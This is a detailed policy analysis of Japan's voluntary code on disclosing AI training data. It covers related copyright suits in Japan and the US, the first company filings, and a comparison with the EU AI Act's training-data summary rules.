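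Perplexity first replied to Yomiuri that it was "deeply sorry for the misunderstanding this has caused in Japan" and was trying to understand the claims. By May 2026 it was disputing both suits, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). No judgment had been reported, so the cases show that outside evidence was enough to file a suit, but not yet whether it was enough to win one.

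The news publisher Dow Jones sued Perplexity in an earlier American case, in October 2024, and Perplexity argued that its search relied on publicly available facts, which copyright does not protect. If it argues the same in Tokyo, the court will have to compare the wording of the answers with that of the articles. The newspapers can make this comparison with saved answers. They might still need Perplexity's records to show how long it stored the articles or how many users received each answer.

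Other news organisations complained to Perplexity without announcing a lawsuit. According to the newspaper association's slides, on 1 December 2025 the Mainichi and Sankei newspapers and the news agency Kyodo sent it letters of protest, and 48 companies belonging to Kyodo issued a statement. These organisations presumably have server logs too, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the only reason they held back. They may have preferred to let Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi pay for the test cases.

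### The complaint about Sora 2

The main evidence in the dispute over OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, was its output. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and users soon made clips containing familiar anime and game characters. On 27 October, the anti-piracy body CODA wrote to OpenAI on behalf of its members, asking the company not to train on their works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints and questions about Sora 2's videos.

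CODA had no list of Sora 2's training data. Because so many of the model's clips closely resembled Japanese works, CODA concluded that OpenAI had trained on them. It then argued that copying works for training may infringe copyright when, as with Sora 2, the output reproduces or closely resembles particular works.

The inference that OpenAI trained on the works seems sound, since a model could hardly draw a particular character accurately unless its training data included that character in some form. The legal argument is less secure, because lookalikes are weaker evidence of an enjoyment purpose if users asked for them, as many Sora users presumably did. CODA could not see from the clips what OpenAI's engineers had intended.

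CODA also objected to OpenAI expecting rights holders to opt out. It said that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a lack of prior objections does not protect a company from liability. This is a good argument about infringing videos, but it does not hold for training in general, because Article 30-4 usually makes permission unnecessary.

On 3 October, before the letter, OpenAI responded to wider criticism by promising rights holders more detailed control over the use of their characters in Sora. The promise covered what users could generate but did not settle CODA's demand about training. On 31 October the Japan Cartoonists Association published a joint statement that, according to Ota and Sasaki, called on AI companies to obtain permission, make their training data transparent and pay the owners.

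CODA was able to complain on the basis of lookalike outputs alone. But its members evidently wanted to know more than they could learn from those outputs, since CODA later urged the study group to have companies search their data for works that claimants named.

### Has anyone in Japan sued over training alone?

*Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a survey by lawyers at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, includes no such case among the notable events of 2025 (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, 2026). Apart from the newspapers' suits, it describes one criminal case about AI and copyright. In November 2025, police referred a man to prosecutors for copying images that another person had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using more than 20,000 prompts. The evidence was a copied picture, and Stable Diffusion's training data did not matter. The later Osaka lawsuit over pictures of hair models is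 also about what somebody did with existing images.

In each of these cases, the person complaining could see the alleged copying. This fits the broadcasters' view that copyright owners need to know about a use before they can act on it. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Article 30-4 normally permits training. A lawyer might tell an illustrator not to sue even if the developer had published a complete list of her pictures in its dataset.

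The small number of lawsuits over AI training isn't enough to show that creators lack information. The cost of suing or the breadth of the exception could also explain it, and better disclosure wouldn't change either.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in California in August 2024. Their case led to the largest payment so far over books in an AI company's collection.

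They began with public information. Anthropic had acknowledged using The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Its makers had described its contents, which included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Other people had made Books3 searchable by author and title, so a writer could check for her own books without asking Anthropic.

ABEJA could fairly count this as a suit filed without a duty to disclose. But the authors did have some disclosure, because the makers of The Pile had published its contents and Anthropic had said it used The Pile. Without that information, the authors would have found it much harder to explain to a court why they suspected Anthropic of copying their books.

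Evidence that Anthropic produced in discovery then showed that it had downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2021, and at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. An outsider could not have established this from Claude's answers. A model that can discuss a novel may have learned about it from reviews, and even a long quotation would not show which copy of the book the company had used.

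In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, partly because of Anthropic's filters against reproducing them. But he did not extend fair use to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept to build a permanent, general-purpose library. Before discovery, the authors' strongest complaint had seemed to be about training, but the evidence gave them a better claim about how Anthropic had acquired the books.

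The parties still had to work out who owned the books. The next month, Judge Alsup allowed the authors to represent other owners of books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not owners of books that appeared only in Books3. The two pirate libraries had catalogues with details such as titles, authors and ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify books. Books3 had helped the authors start their case, but its information was too poor to identify the works and their owners reliably, so it was not a basis for payment.

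The catalogues allowed the lawyers to reduce more than seven million files to a list of about 482,000 works. The lawyers removed duplicates and books that did not meet the conditions of the case, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Authors and publishers could search the list online and submit a claim without having to prove separately that Anthropic had copied their books.

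Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each work before lawyers' fees and other costs. *AIに記事を学習されても使用料は支払われない？* (Kobayashi, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. In early September, payments still had no start date. Kobayashi stresses that Anthropic paid for using pirate libraries, not for training as such.

A Japanese author who obtained the same list might not have the same claim, because Article 30-4 does not expressly require a lawful source. She would probably need other evidence, such as evidence that the developer wanted to reproduce her writing. She would also have more trouble getting the list, because Japanese courts can order a party to produce particular documents but have no equivalent of broad American discovery.

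The case did address the publishers' concern about cost, but through a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, rather than through disclosure. Three authors and their lawyers brought the suit, and most of the owners on the list never had to hire a lawyer for a trial. Japan has no comparable class action for copyright owners, so even with a perfect list of works, each owner could be left to decide whether to sue for a small sum.

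### What do the other American suits show?

American publishers have continued to sue without a full list of the training data. In June 2026, owners of nearly 400 newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for scraping their content to train ChatGPT and Copilot (Japan Herald, *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*). In October, the owner of *USA Today* and its local papers sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, alleging that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of their articles (久遠, 2026, *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴 損害賠償2億5000万ドル超を請求*).

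ABEJA was therefore right that copyright owners can sue over training before a developer discloses its data. But an American plaintiff who files with incomplete information can expect to learn more through discovery. In September 2026, for example, evidence in court showed that OpenAI had also downloaded pirated books from LibGen and other sources for training (Takano [鷹野], 2026, *「OpenAIもLibGenなど海賊版をダウンロードしてAI学習していたことが法廷で明らかに」*). A Japanese plaintiff takes a greater risk by filing first and hoping to find the important documents later, so the number of American suits is poor evidence that Japanese creators can do without disclosure.

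Discovery can also be slow and contentious. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked a judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accused the company of deleting conversation logs. If these allegations are correct, even publishers with experienced lawyers and a court's help waited two years to learn that a search was possible.

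The allegation also bears on an objection to the code from JEITA, the electronics industry body. JEITA told the study group that a model compresses what it learns into parameters and does not keep the URLs, so a company would struggle to confirm that it had trained on a particular link. This is a fair description of a model, but a company may also have kept the dataset, which software can search. Whether a search is practical depends on the company's records, and a start-up may have much less to search than OpenAI.

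### Which claimants needed the training data?

The newspapers that sued over an answer engine did not need disclosure to do so. They had logs from their own websites, and the service displayed what it had taken from them. A large publisher with the same kind of complaint can probably sue in the same way, although the Tokyo court has yet to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

Many individual creators have less evidence, even against the same kind of service. If the illustrator posts her fox on a social network, only the network has the server log, so she cannot count a crawler's visits or tell whether it took one picture or all 300. She may still find a near copy of the fox and sue over that output, because close similarity can support an inference of dependence.

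To sue over training, the American authors first needed public information about the data. They then needed Anthropic's own records to identify the books it would pay for. This may not work as well for pictures. Books have titles and ISBNs, and the pirate libraries had already catalogued them, but an illustration on a web page often has neither a title nor a reliable link to its owner. The AI developer may not have recorded where it found the picture either. ABEJA told the study group that if a developer had not logged a past crawl, nobody could now reconstruct which pages it downloaded.

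Some large rights holders can get information through business relationships. At the April hearing, a lawyer on the study group asked whether any foreign company disclosed data in detail. The Recording Industry Association of Japan replied that its international counterpart knew of large technology companies that routinely did so. It did not name them, but explained that the record industry works with such companies as partners as well as opposing them. An independent illustrator has no such relationship with an AI company, so she would gain more from a reliable answer under Principle 2.

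Principle 1 could also help claimants, as Anthropic's openness about The Pile helped the American authors to sue. It covers the public datasets a company used, and a creator can sometimes search such a dataset herself. But the American lawsuit also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend describing the data only as "public datasets", without naming them.

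## What have companies disclosed so far?

On 27 October 2026, the government's public list contained five AI businesses: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. All five had filed the day before, when filings opened. Akinai compared their statements and found that the companies handle individual questions about training data differently. Google and ABEJA decline to answer them, while SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Sarashina language models, answers them within limits.

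### Who had filed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not on the list on 27 October. NTT and Preferred Networks, which both develop Japanese language models, were also absent, as were specialist services such as Midjourney for images, Runway for video and Suno for music. The secretariat warns that there may be a delay between filing and appearing on the list, so some of these companies could already have filed by that date, and others may have filed since.

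Google's statement applies to all the generative AI services it offers the Japanese public and to the foundation models (large general-purpose models) behind them. Google offers image and video generators as well as chatbots, so the illustrator with the fox can at least read one major image company's position.

A company that hasn't filed may still publish some of the information Principle 1 covers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the names of their crawlers. Four days after filings opened, OpenAI and Microsoft joined Google in backing the shared robots.txt signal about training, ITmedia NEWS reported. But a company outside the code hasn't agreed to explain what it leaves out, and a creator who wants to compare it with Google has to search its help pages.

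OpenAI and Microsoft belong to BSA, which in August welcomed two concessions, the code's non-binding status and its narrower coverage, but neither company was on the list by 27 October. Most of the start-ups that criticised the draft were also absent. ABEJA's April statement to the study group named eleven companies, including Stockmark, Ridge-i and the video-model developer AIdeaLab, but only ABEJA was on the list six months later. Some of the other ten may fall outside the code because they work for individual clients, but ABEJA deserves some credit for publishing its refusal where people can criticise it.

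Truth-Science and By My Side Labs are much less well known. The secretariat publishes only a business's name and web address, so a creator has to read the linked page to find out who runs a small filer and what it offers.

### Three positions on individual questions

Jiji Press had described the businesses that would file as those accepting all or part of the code. Google and ABEJA each accepted it in part, declining two of its three principles.

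| | Google | ABEJA | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the statement | Dated PDF | Web page | Web page |
| What a creator can use without asking | A list of Google's crawlers, and a setting that refuses training | The part of its training datasets that ABEJA has published | A policy on how the company handles requests |
| Questions from rights holders (Principle 2) | Declines | Declines | Answers as far as it considers reasonable |
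| Questions from users (Principle 3) | Declines | Declines | Answers on the same terms |
| Reason or limit | Models do not store addresses; no reliable way to tell outsiders; trade secrets and safety | It does not hold the addresses that it crawled for its datasets | Depends on how it has stored and managed its records |

Akinai's comparison is mainly about Principles 2 and 3, and does not give the companies' entries on types of data or pirate sites.

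The setting in Google's column is Google-Extended, which Google introduced in 2023. It is a name that a site's owner can put in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. If the owner disallows it, Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the pages for search, but Google does not use those pages to train its Gemini models. This helps an illustrator who wants to keep her next picture out of training, but she can't use it to find out what Google has already used. Her server log doesn't show this either, because a visit for search looks the same as a visit that also supplies training data.

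Before the code was final, companies had also worried about Principle 1. In its January comment *意見書*, the Japan Internet Providers Association (2026) supported transparency in principle but argued that a model's architecture and design specifications are technical intellectual property. Google nevertheless went through the items in Principle 1, and both Google and ABEJA refused outright only under the other two principles. This makes sense for a company, because it can write an outline once, in words its lawyers have chosen, while an answer to the illustrator is a specific fact that she may use in court.

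The different formats make the statements harder to compare. According to the Cabinet Office, one respondent to the consultation asked for comparable, machine-readable entries. Another comment proposed checking the history of corrections to deal with false statements. A dated PDF helps a little with false statements because a reader can save it and compare it with next year's version, whereas a company can change a web page without leaving a visible trace.

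### What could a creator learn from an entry about data?

SB Intuitions described its training data before the code existed. According to its page for Sarashina2, a model it released in 2024, the Japanese text came from the Japanese part of Common Crawl, and about a trillion tokens remained after cleaning. The English text came from SlimPajama, a public dataset, from which SB Intuitions removed Books3 because of copyright infringement. Books3 is the collection of pirated books that helped the American authors start their case against Anthropic.

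Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that crawls billions of web pages at a time and gives the results away. It also publishes an index of addresses, where anyone can look up a page or a whole domain and see which pages its crawler captured, and when.

The cook who writes about regional noodles could read SB Intuitions' description, search the index for her blog and find out within minutes whether Common Crawl had captured her essays. She could do this without preparing a lawsuit or promising anything about how she used the result. She still wouldn't know whether SB Intuitions had trained on the essays, because cleaning removes a great deal of text, and she would also need to know which of Common Crawl's many crawls the company used. But if the index showed no captures, she could probably rule out Common Crawl as the source and save herself a request.

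The description is useful because it names Common Crawl, which a reader can look up. The government's sample entry for web crawling is "Conducted", which identifies no source. The company could comply with Principle 1 using either kind of entry.

ABEJA's advice to search its published datasets is harder to follow. The page for a Japanese model that ABEJA released in 2022 lists its sources as Wikipedia and two large collections of web text, CC-100 and OSCAR. The cook could download the Japanese part of CC-100 and, with some skill and patience, search many gigabytes for one of her sentences. But she couldn't search for her blog's address, because the people who compiled CC-100 kept only the plain text and left out the page addresses. This also makes ABEJA's reason for declining more believable, since a developer that trains on such a collection may not have the addresses.

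### Can a company look up an address?

Google argues that a system for answering questions about individual URLs does not reflect current technical reality. It says a foundation model contains neither the original training data nor the URLs, because it is not a database that preserves its training material. Google also says it currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it trained on a particular URL, and that publishing such information could expose trade secrets or sensitive information about safety.

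The first reason is the one JEITA gave the study group. It holds for models, but a company would look for an address in its stored datasets.

The argument about models would be a good answer to someone who wanted to trace an output to its source. If the illustrator asked which of several billion pictures led an image service to generate her fox, even a developer that had kept every file would struggle to tell her, because each training picture changes the model's weights slightly and the effects mix together.

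*OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool for tracing text from the OLMo models, which were developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data. The tool searches more than four trillion tokens of that data within seconds to find passages with exactly the same wording as a model's answer. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same phrase from many places, or produced it from general knowledge of the language.

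OLMoTrace therefore does not support the idea that a company could explain where an output came from, but it does show that a large dataset can be searched quickly. Looking up an address is also much simpler than matching every phrase in an answer.

If a developer trained on ten billion pages and converted each page's address into an eight-byte numerical code, the complete list would take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes, so the chance that an address outside the dataset would match one by accident is roughly one in two billion. The developer would have to make the list while it still had the addresses, but storing it would cost very little compared with training the model.

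Besides Common Crawl, other well-known datasets already allow this kind of search:

- **C4.** Google researchers made this dataset from Common Crawl in 2019 to train a language model called T5. In 2023 *The Washington Post*, working with Ai2, let readers search it by domain. It contained text from about 15 million websites, and the reporters found a notorious pirate e-book site among its 200 largest sources.
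- **LAION-5B.** This collection for training image models consists of nearly six billion captions and the web addresses of the matching pictures. A developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, so it cannot use the dataset without having them at some point.

Google's Search Console also lets a website's owner enter a page's address and see when Google last crawled it for search. Google can evidently manage records of individual addresses on an enormous scale and report them to the right person. It may not keep a similar record of which pages went into each training set, and someone would have to connect the crawl records to the training sets.

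None of this shows what Google or ABEJA has in its closed datasets. The open projects published or kept addresses so that other people could use them. A commercial developer may have bought text from a supplier that removed the addresses, or combined dozens of sources and deleted the originals to save space. It could not then recover the addresses from the text. News organisations have alleged in an American court that OpenAI had tools to search its training data for their articles, but even if true, this concerns only OpenAI.

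Google's concern about reliability is also partly justified. The illustrator would probably send the address of the gallery page where her fox appears, but an image dataset may instead list the address of the image file, which could be on a hosting company's domain. The company would then truthfully report that the address she sent was not in its data, even though the picture was. A search could also miss a page that has moved or has several addresses.

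These problems are a reason for a company to describe the limits of its answer, but they don't explain why it could never answer. For instance, it could say that it had searched datasets from 2025 onwards for the domain but had not searched for copies elsewhere. That would help the illustrator more than silence, and she could then send the file's address as well.

### Seed addresses and missing logs

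ABEJA objects that an operator may have no record of the pages its crawler visited. A crawler normally starts from a short list of seed addresses and follows the links it finds there. The operator chooses the seeds but not each later page, and might not know that the crawler reached the cook's blog. ABEJA pointed out to the study group in April that the list of pages is lost if nobody logged the crawl.

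That is probably true of many old crawls. But a running crawler has to record which addresses it has visited, or it would fetch the same pages repeatedly. The standard file format for web archives also stores each page's address next to its contents. So the information usually exists for a while before the operator discards it or fails to save it.

"We do not hold the URLs" may well be a sufficient answer about data that ABEJA collected in the past, but it is a much weaker reason for declining questions about future models. If ABEJA crawls the web again, it can easily keep the list of addresses. If it gets the data from somebody else, it can ask for the addresses or choose a dataset that includes them.

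ABEJA has also released Japanese models that extend Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the original training data for these models came through Alibaba, so ABEJA could not answer fully even with perfect records of its own work. It could still name Alibaba, which readers can already identify from the word "Qwen" in the models' names. But Alibaba was not among the five filers, so it might not answer if the cook asked it next.

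### Do the refusals meet the code's standard?

A company that declines to follow Principles 2 and 3 must give a reason, and it can cite the lack of a system only if it says when it will have one. Watanabe warns companies not to overlook this. He sees the code as more about what a company can explain when a business partner, rights holder or user asks than about eliminating infringement.

Google's explanation falls short of that standard in places. Its point about models does not answer the question in Principle 2. The lack of a reliable mechanism is relevant, but if Google hasn't built one, it should say when it expects to, and Akinai notes that Google gave no date. If Google means that nobody could build one, it should explain why searching its stored datasets is technically impossible.

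The appeal to trade secrets is stronger, because the mix of websites used to train a model is valuable to competitors, and someone who asked about enough domains might gradually work out most of it. However, the code's limits on requests and the requester's pledge already reduce that risk, and a company is supposed to discuss a request before withholding an answer on this ground. Google refused in advance, without knowing whether the question would be about a competitor's database or one illustrator's website. It could have accepted the principle and withheld only the sensitive answers.

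ABEJA comes closer, because it states a definite fact about its own records. If it has no addresses, it cannot check one. But it should explain whether it deleted the addresses, never saved them or never received them, and whether it plans to keep them from now on. It should also explain how this fits with its position in April, when it accepted that companies could give answers about a website's main domain. It was speaking for eleven companies then, so it may have had other companies' records in mind.

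SB Intuitions says it will report whether an address is in the training or validation data or in the sources of that data, so it does not need to explain a refusal. Its statement covers Sarashina3 and some other models. The company has published a policy with rough guides to the scope and timing of its answers, and people apply through an online form.

The phrase about where the data came from could make an answer easier to get but less informative. If SB Intuitions used Common Crawl again and found the cook's blog there, it could confirm that the blog was in the source data without knowing whether her essays remained after cleaning. She should ask whether the company means the source data or the cleaned data.

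SB Intuitions responds to requests only within limits it considers reasonable. This is broadly in line with the code, which asks a company to check only what it can easily access. But the company decides what is reasonable, and poor records would allow it to answer very little. In the worst case, the cook would get no more from SB Intuitions than from ABEJA. Outsiders could tell how the policy works if the company published how many requests it received and answered, but the code does not ask for these figures.

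The code also gives companies little help in writing a good explanation. In its *Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office's Draft* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy had complained that the standard was unclear and asked for examples of good practice. The English samples issued with the final code, the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*, still include an instruction to refer to them when commenting in the consultation, which had closed seven months earlier. The Japanese samples also gave Google and ABEJA no example of how to decline a question about a URL.

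### Reactions and follow-up

On 1 September, before any company had filed, Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, an article for a video game news site, that the Japanese public doubted the code because it was not binding. The first filings partly support these doubts, since creators can put individual questions to SB Intuitions but not to Google, whose products far more of them are likely to encounter.

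The filings don't fit the simplest version of the complaint about foreign companies. Google's filing gives some support to Fukui's fear that large foreign platforms would only appear to comply, but ABEJA, a Japanese company, declined the same two principles as Google in fewer words. Most of the other large foreign companies had not even appeared to comply.

One respondent to the consultation had argued that disclosure is a real deterrent, even though some businesses call it meaningless. This is more plausible for promises about future conduct than for the refusals. If Google says that it honours Google-Extended, a site owner who finds evidence that it doesn't can quote the statement. A statement that nobody can look up a URL gives outsiders very little that they could show to be false. Another respondent wanted the government to start considering legislation if a certain number of businesses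 did not follow the code, but did not say how many. It is also unclear whether Google would count as not following it, because it declined two principles in a way the code allows.

At a press conference on 23 October, three days before filings opened, Digital Minister Furukawa said officials would watch how companies filed, follow up, and update the code when necessary. The secretariat, with help from ministries and industry bodies, is also encouraging companies to file.

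The FAQ that the secretariat mentioned in August would help companies, particularly if it settled whether they may decline all questions in advance by citing trade secrets. The secretariat's documents that Akinai consulted at the end of October included the code, the filing instructions and the list, but no FAQ. Official answers would be especially useful because the secretariat does not judge individual statements. It could explain in general terms, without criticising Google by name, that describing what a model stores does not establish what is in a dataset.

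The Digital Agency may give companies another reason to improve their explanations. It is considering changes to its guideline on government use of generative AI, including whether to add material from other guidelines such as the code. If it did, a ministry choosing a chatbot might ask the supplier what it had disclosed and why it had declined to disclose the rest. Companies should normally review their statements every year, so Google's first review is due around October 2027.

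## How does Japan's arrangement differ from those of the EU and the United States?

EU law requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, and it lets copyright owners opt out of commercial training. The summary helps owners check whether a company respected their opt-out. Japan's code calls for a similar outline, but Japanese law gives owners no general right to opt out. The United States has no national disclosure rule, and its courts are still deciding when training is lawful.

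### What a European creator can check

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow copying for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. It sets two conditions that Article 30-4 lacks. The person mining a work must have lawful access to it, and under Article 4(3) the owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. Owners can reserve this right for online material in a machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

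The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. In Like Company v Google, the first such case before the Court, Advocate General Szpunar advised that Article 4 generally does (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, and he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He did not think the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits copyright exceptions, called for a narrower reading of Article 4. The test's last step, that a use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner, is worded almost the same as the proviso in Article 30-4.

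The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, builds on the opt-out. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3). Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary will help rights holders assess how far a company respected the conditions for lawful mining.

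Suppose an illustrator in Lyon validly reserves her rights against AI crawlers in March 2025. A company's summary later lists her website, with a collection period of June 2025 to January 2026. The company must have collected her pages after she reserved her rights, so she has part of what she needs for an infringement claim. If the period had started in 2024, she would still need to find out when the crawler visited. She would also have to show that EU copyright law governed the copying, which is doubtful if all the copying happened in Oregon.

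An illustrator in Kyoto could read the same summary and find her site on the list, but her refusal to allow the copying would not normally make it unlawful. If she found a lookalike of her work, the entry could help her show the lookalike's dependence on the original. It might also help the owner of a database sold for analysis. But a list of websites reveals very little about the developer's purpose.

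European claimants can have trouble with evidence too. In Like Company, Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. A training summary that listed the publisher's website would have made that objection much harder to sustain.

### How much detail does the EU summary contain?

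Companies have to use a template issued in July 2025 by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a company that crawled the web to list the top 10% of domains by how much content it took from them. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

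A large developer that took content from two million domains would therefore list 200,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably be among them, but an illustrator's site with 300 pictures could easily be among the 1.8 million left out. The template does not require a company to identify individual works.

The domain list also leaves out pages the company obtained through a public dataset such as Common Crawl. The company instead names and links to each large dataset. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data used for the same type of content, such as text or images. The illustrator may then be able to search the dataset herself.

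The template protects trade secrets mainly by requiring less detail about some sources. For licensed data, a company discloses only that it has licences and what types of content they cover. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known or it chooses to reveal them. It reports the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

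### Enforcement as of December 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the EU market when it took effect. A company may leave gaps in an older model's summary if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as it identifies and justifies the gaps. This limited allowance is a little like "comply or explain", but the duty itself is binding.

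The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Omnibus amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that they did not delay the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Office can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

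The Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether the company trained on a particular picture. The illustrator in Lyon can report a suspected breach of the Act through an online complaint tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). To get compensation for infringement, she would still have to sue or settle.

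### The two sets of rules compared

| | Japan's code | EU AI Act and template |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; comply or explain | Binding |
| Who discloses? | Developers, and companies that build AI into public services | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Official review | None of the content | The AI Office can check the summary, but not work by work |
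| Crawled websites | The government's sample entry is "Conducted" | Top 10% of domains; fewer for small companies |
| Data for RAG | Included | Optional, unless the model learns from it |
| Model architecture | Public outline | For authorities and companies building on the model |
| Individual questions | Answer about a reference URL, or explain why not | The Commission recommends answering about unlisted domains |
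| Updates | Yearly review | Every six months if further training changes the summary; sooner for major changes |

The AI Act does not require companies to answer individual questions, but in the template's explanatory notice the Commission encourages them to tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a domain that is not on their list. Rights holders do not have to be preparing a lawsuit to ask, so in that respect the recommendation is more generous than Principle 2. But a company that ignores it does not have to publish a reason.

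The EU list also makes Google's refusal to answer questions under the code harder to accept. Google told Japanese readers that it had no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it had trained on a particular URL. But for any new general-purpose model that it trains on crawled pages and offers in the EU, it must list the main domains whose content it used. This suggests that Google could answer some questions about domains, even if it can't look up every page.

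Creators in Japan can benefit directly from the EU rules, because companies publish their training-data summaries. If a foreign company has not accepted Japan's code but offers its model in Europe, a Japanese newspaper may learn more from the company's EU summary than it would from an outline under Principle 1.

### Is the code out of line with EU law?

The December 2025 draft cited the EU's AI Act as a model, but the final code does not. At the April hearing, ABEJA said it was completely wrong to think that the code matched EU law. According to the minutes of 23 April, it said that the Act contains nothing like Principles 2 and 3, and that EU providers can give information about a model's architecture to authorities and business customers in confidence, whereas the code asks companies to publish it.

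ABEJA also worried that a customer, such as an online shop selling health food or cosmetics, might add a chatbot to its site and then have to publish technical information about AI that nobody there understood. In the EU, the model's provider has to write the summary, so a shop that only adds a chatbot does not.

The code covers more companies and more subjects than the EU summary. ABEJA accepted that the code's item on training data matched the EU rule, but they match only in subject, because an entry like "Conducted" reveals far less than a list of domains. JEITA called the code stricter in many respects and told the hearing that EU disclosure goes only to authorities and companies building on a model, but anyone can read the EU training summary. ABEJA also went too far in claiming that EU companies need not disclose how they protect copyright, since the EU template includes a description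 of their measures for respecting reservations of rights.

Okada Yōsuke explained that members of the study group had debated whether Japan should impose stricter rules than the EU while aiming to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The code is clearly more lenient than the EU's rules in its consequences for companies that refuse to comply.

The publishers' organisations replied that copyright law differs between countries, so it would be unnatural for the two texts to be identical. This seems to me the better way to judge the code. A list of domains is especially useful in the EU because copyright owners there can check it against their reservations. In Japan, where a creator's best claim is usually about an output, Principle 2 is more useful, even though the AI Act has no equivalent.

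The EU rules may also change. The Commission has been consulting on copyright and generative AI, and it wants creators to earn more and AI companies to get easier access to protected works. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), Open Future's response to the consultation, points to a conflict between these aims. Stronger opt-outs would make access harder, and broader exceptions would leave creators unpaid. If Japan copied the current EU text, it might soon have to revise its own rules.

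### The Hiroshima reporting framework

ABEJA preferred the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Companies that develop advanced AI voluntarily answer a common questionnaire on topics including risk management, security, governance and intellectual property, and the OECD publishes their answers. ABEJA argued that this was the true international framework, because few countries apart from South Korea had adopted a law like the EU's.

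The framework has two practical advantages: Japan helped create it, and a company can write one report for readers in several countries. That would address ABEJA's complaint about preparing separate disclosures for Europe and Japan. The code also leaves room for a change, since its notes on Principle 1 say further work on international alignment is expected.

But the framework is designed to show how a company manages AI risks in general. A company can describe its copyright policy without listing the websites it crawled, and the framework has no procedure for answering an illustrator who asks about her own site. It would be a good basis for the parts of Principle 1 on governance and protective measures, but replacing the whole code with it would remove the part most useful to someone with a claim.

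The code could reduce duplication without giving up Principle 2. For example, the secretariat could accept a link to a company's Hiroshima report for governance and to its EU summary for training data. The company would only have to add what those documents leave out, such as data used for RAG.

### The United States

American copyright law has no exception specifically for data analysis, so developers rely on fair use. In each case, courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

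US court rulings on AI training have varied. Two days after Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, another California judge reached the same result for Meta. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

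The federal government has sided with the developers. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York litigation against OpenAI, argued that copying text to train a language model is fair use, mainly because the developer copies the text to build a model, while the original text exists to entertain or educate readers. This is close to the reasoning behind Article 30-4.

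The Department also rejected the theory of market dilution, under which a model's outputs can count against fair use if they compete with the original works without copying them. Sag (2026) agrees in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such. The main view in Japan's General Understanding is similar. The US Copyright Office had supported the dilution theory, so the American government is divided. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

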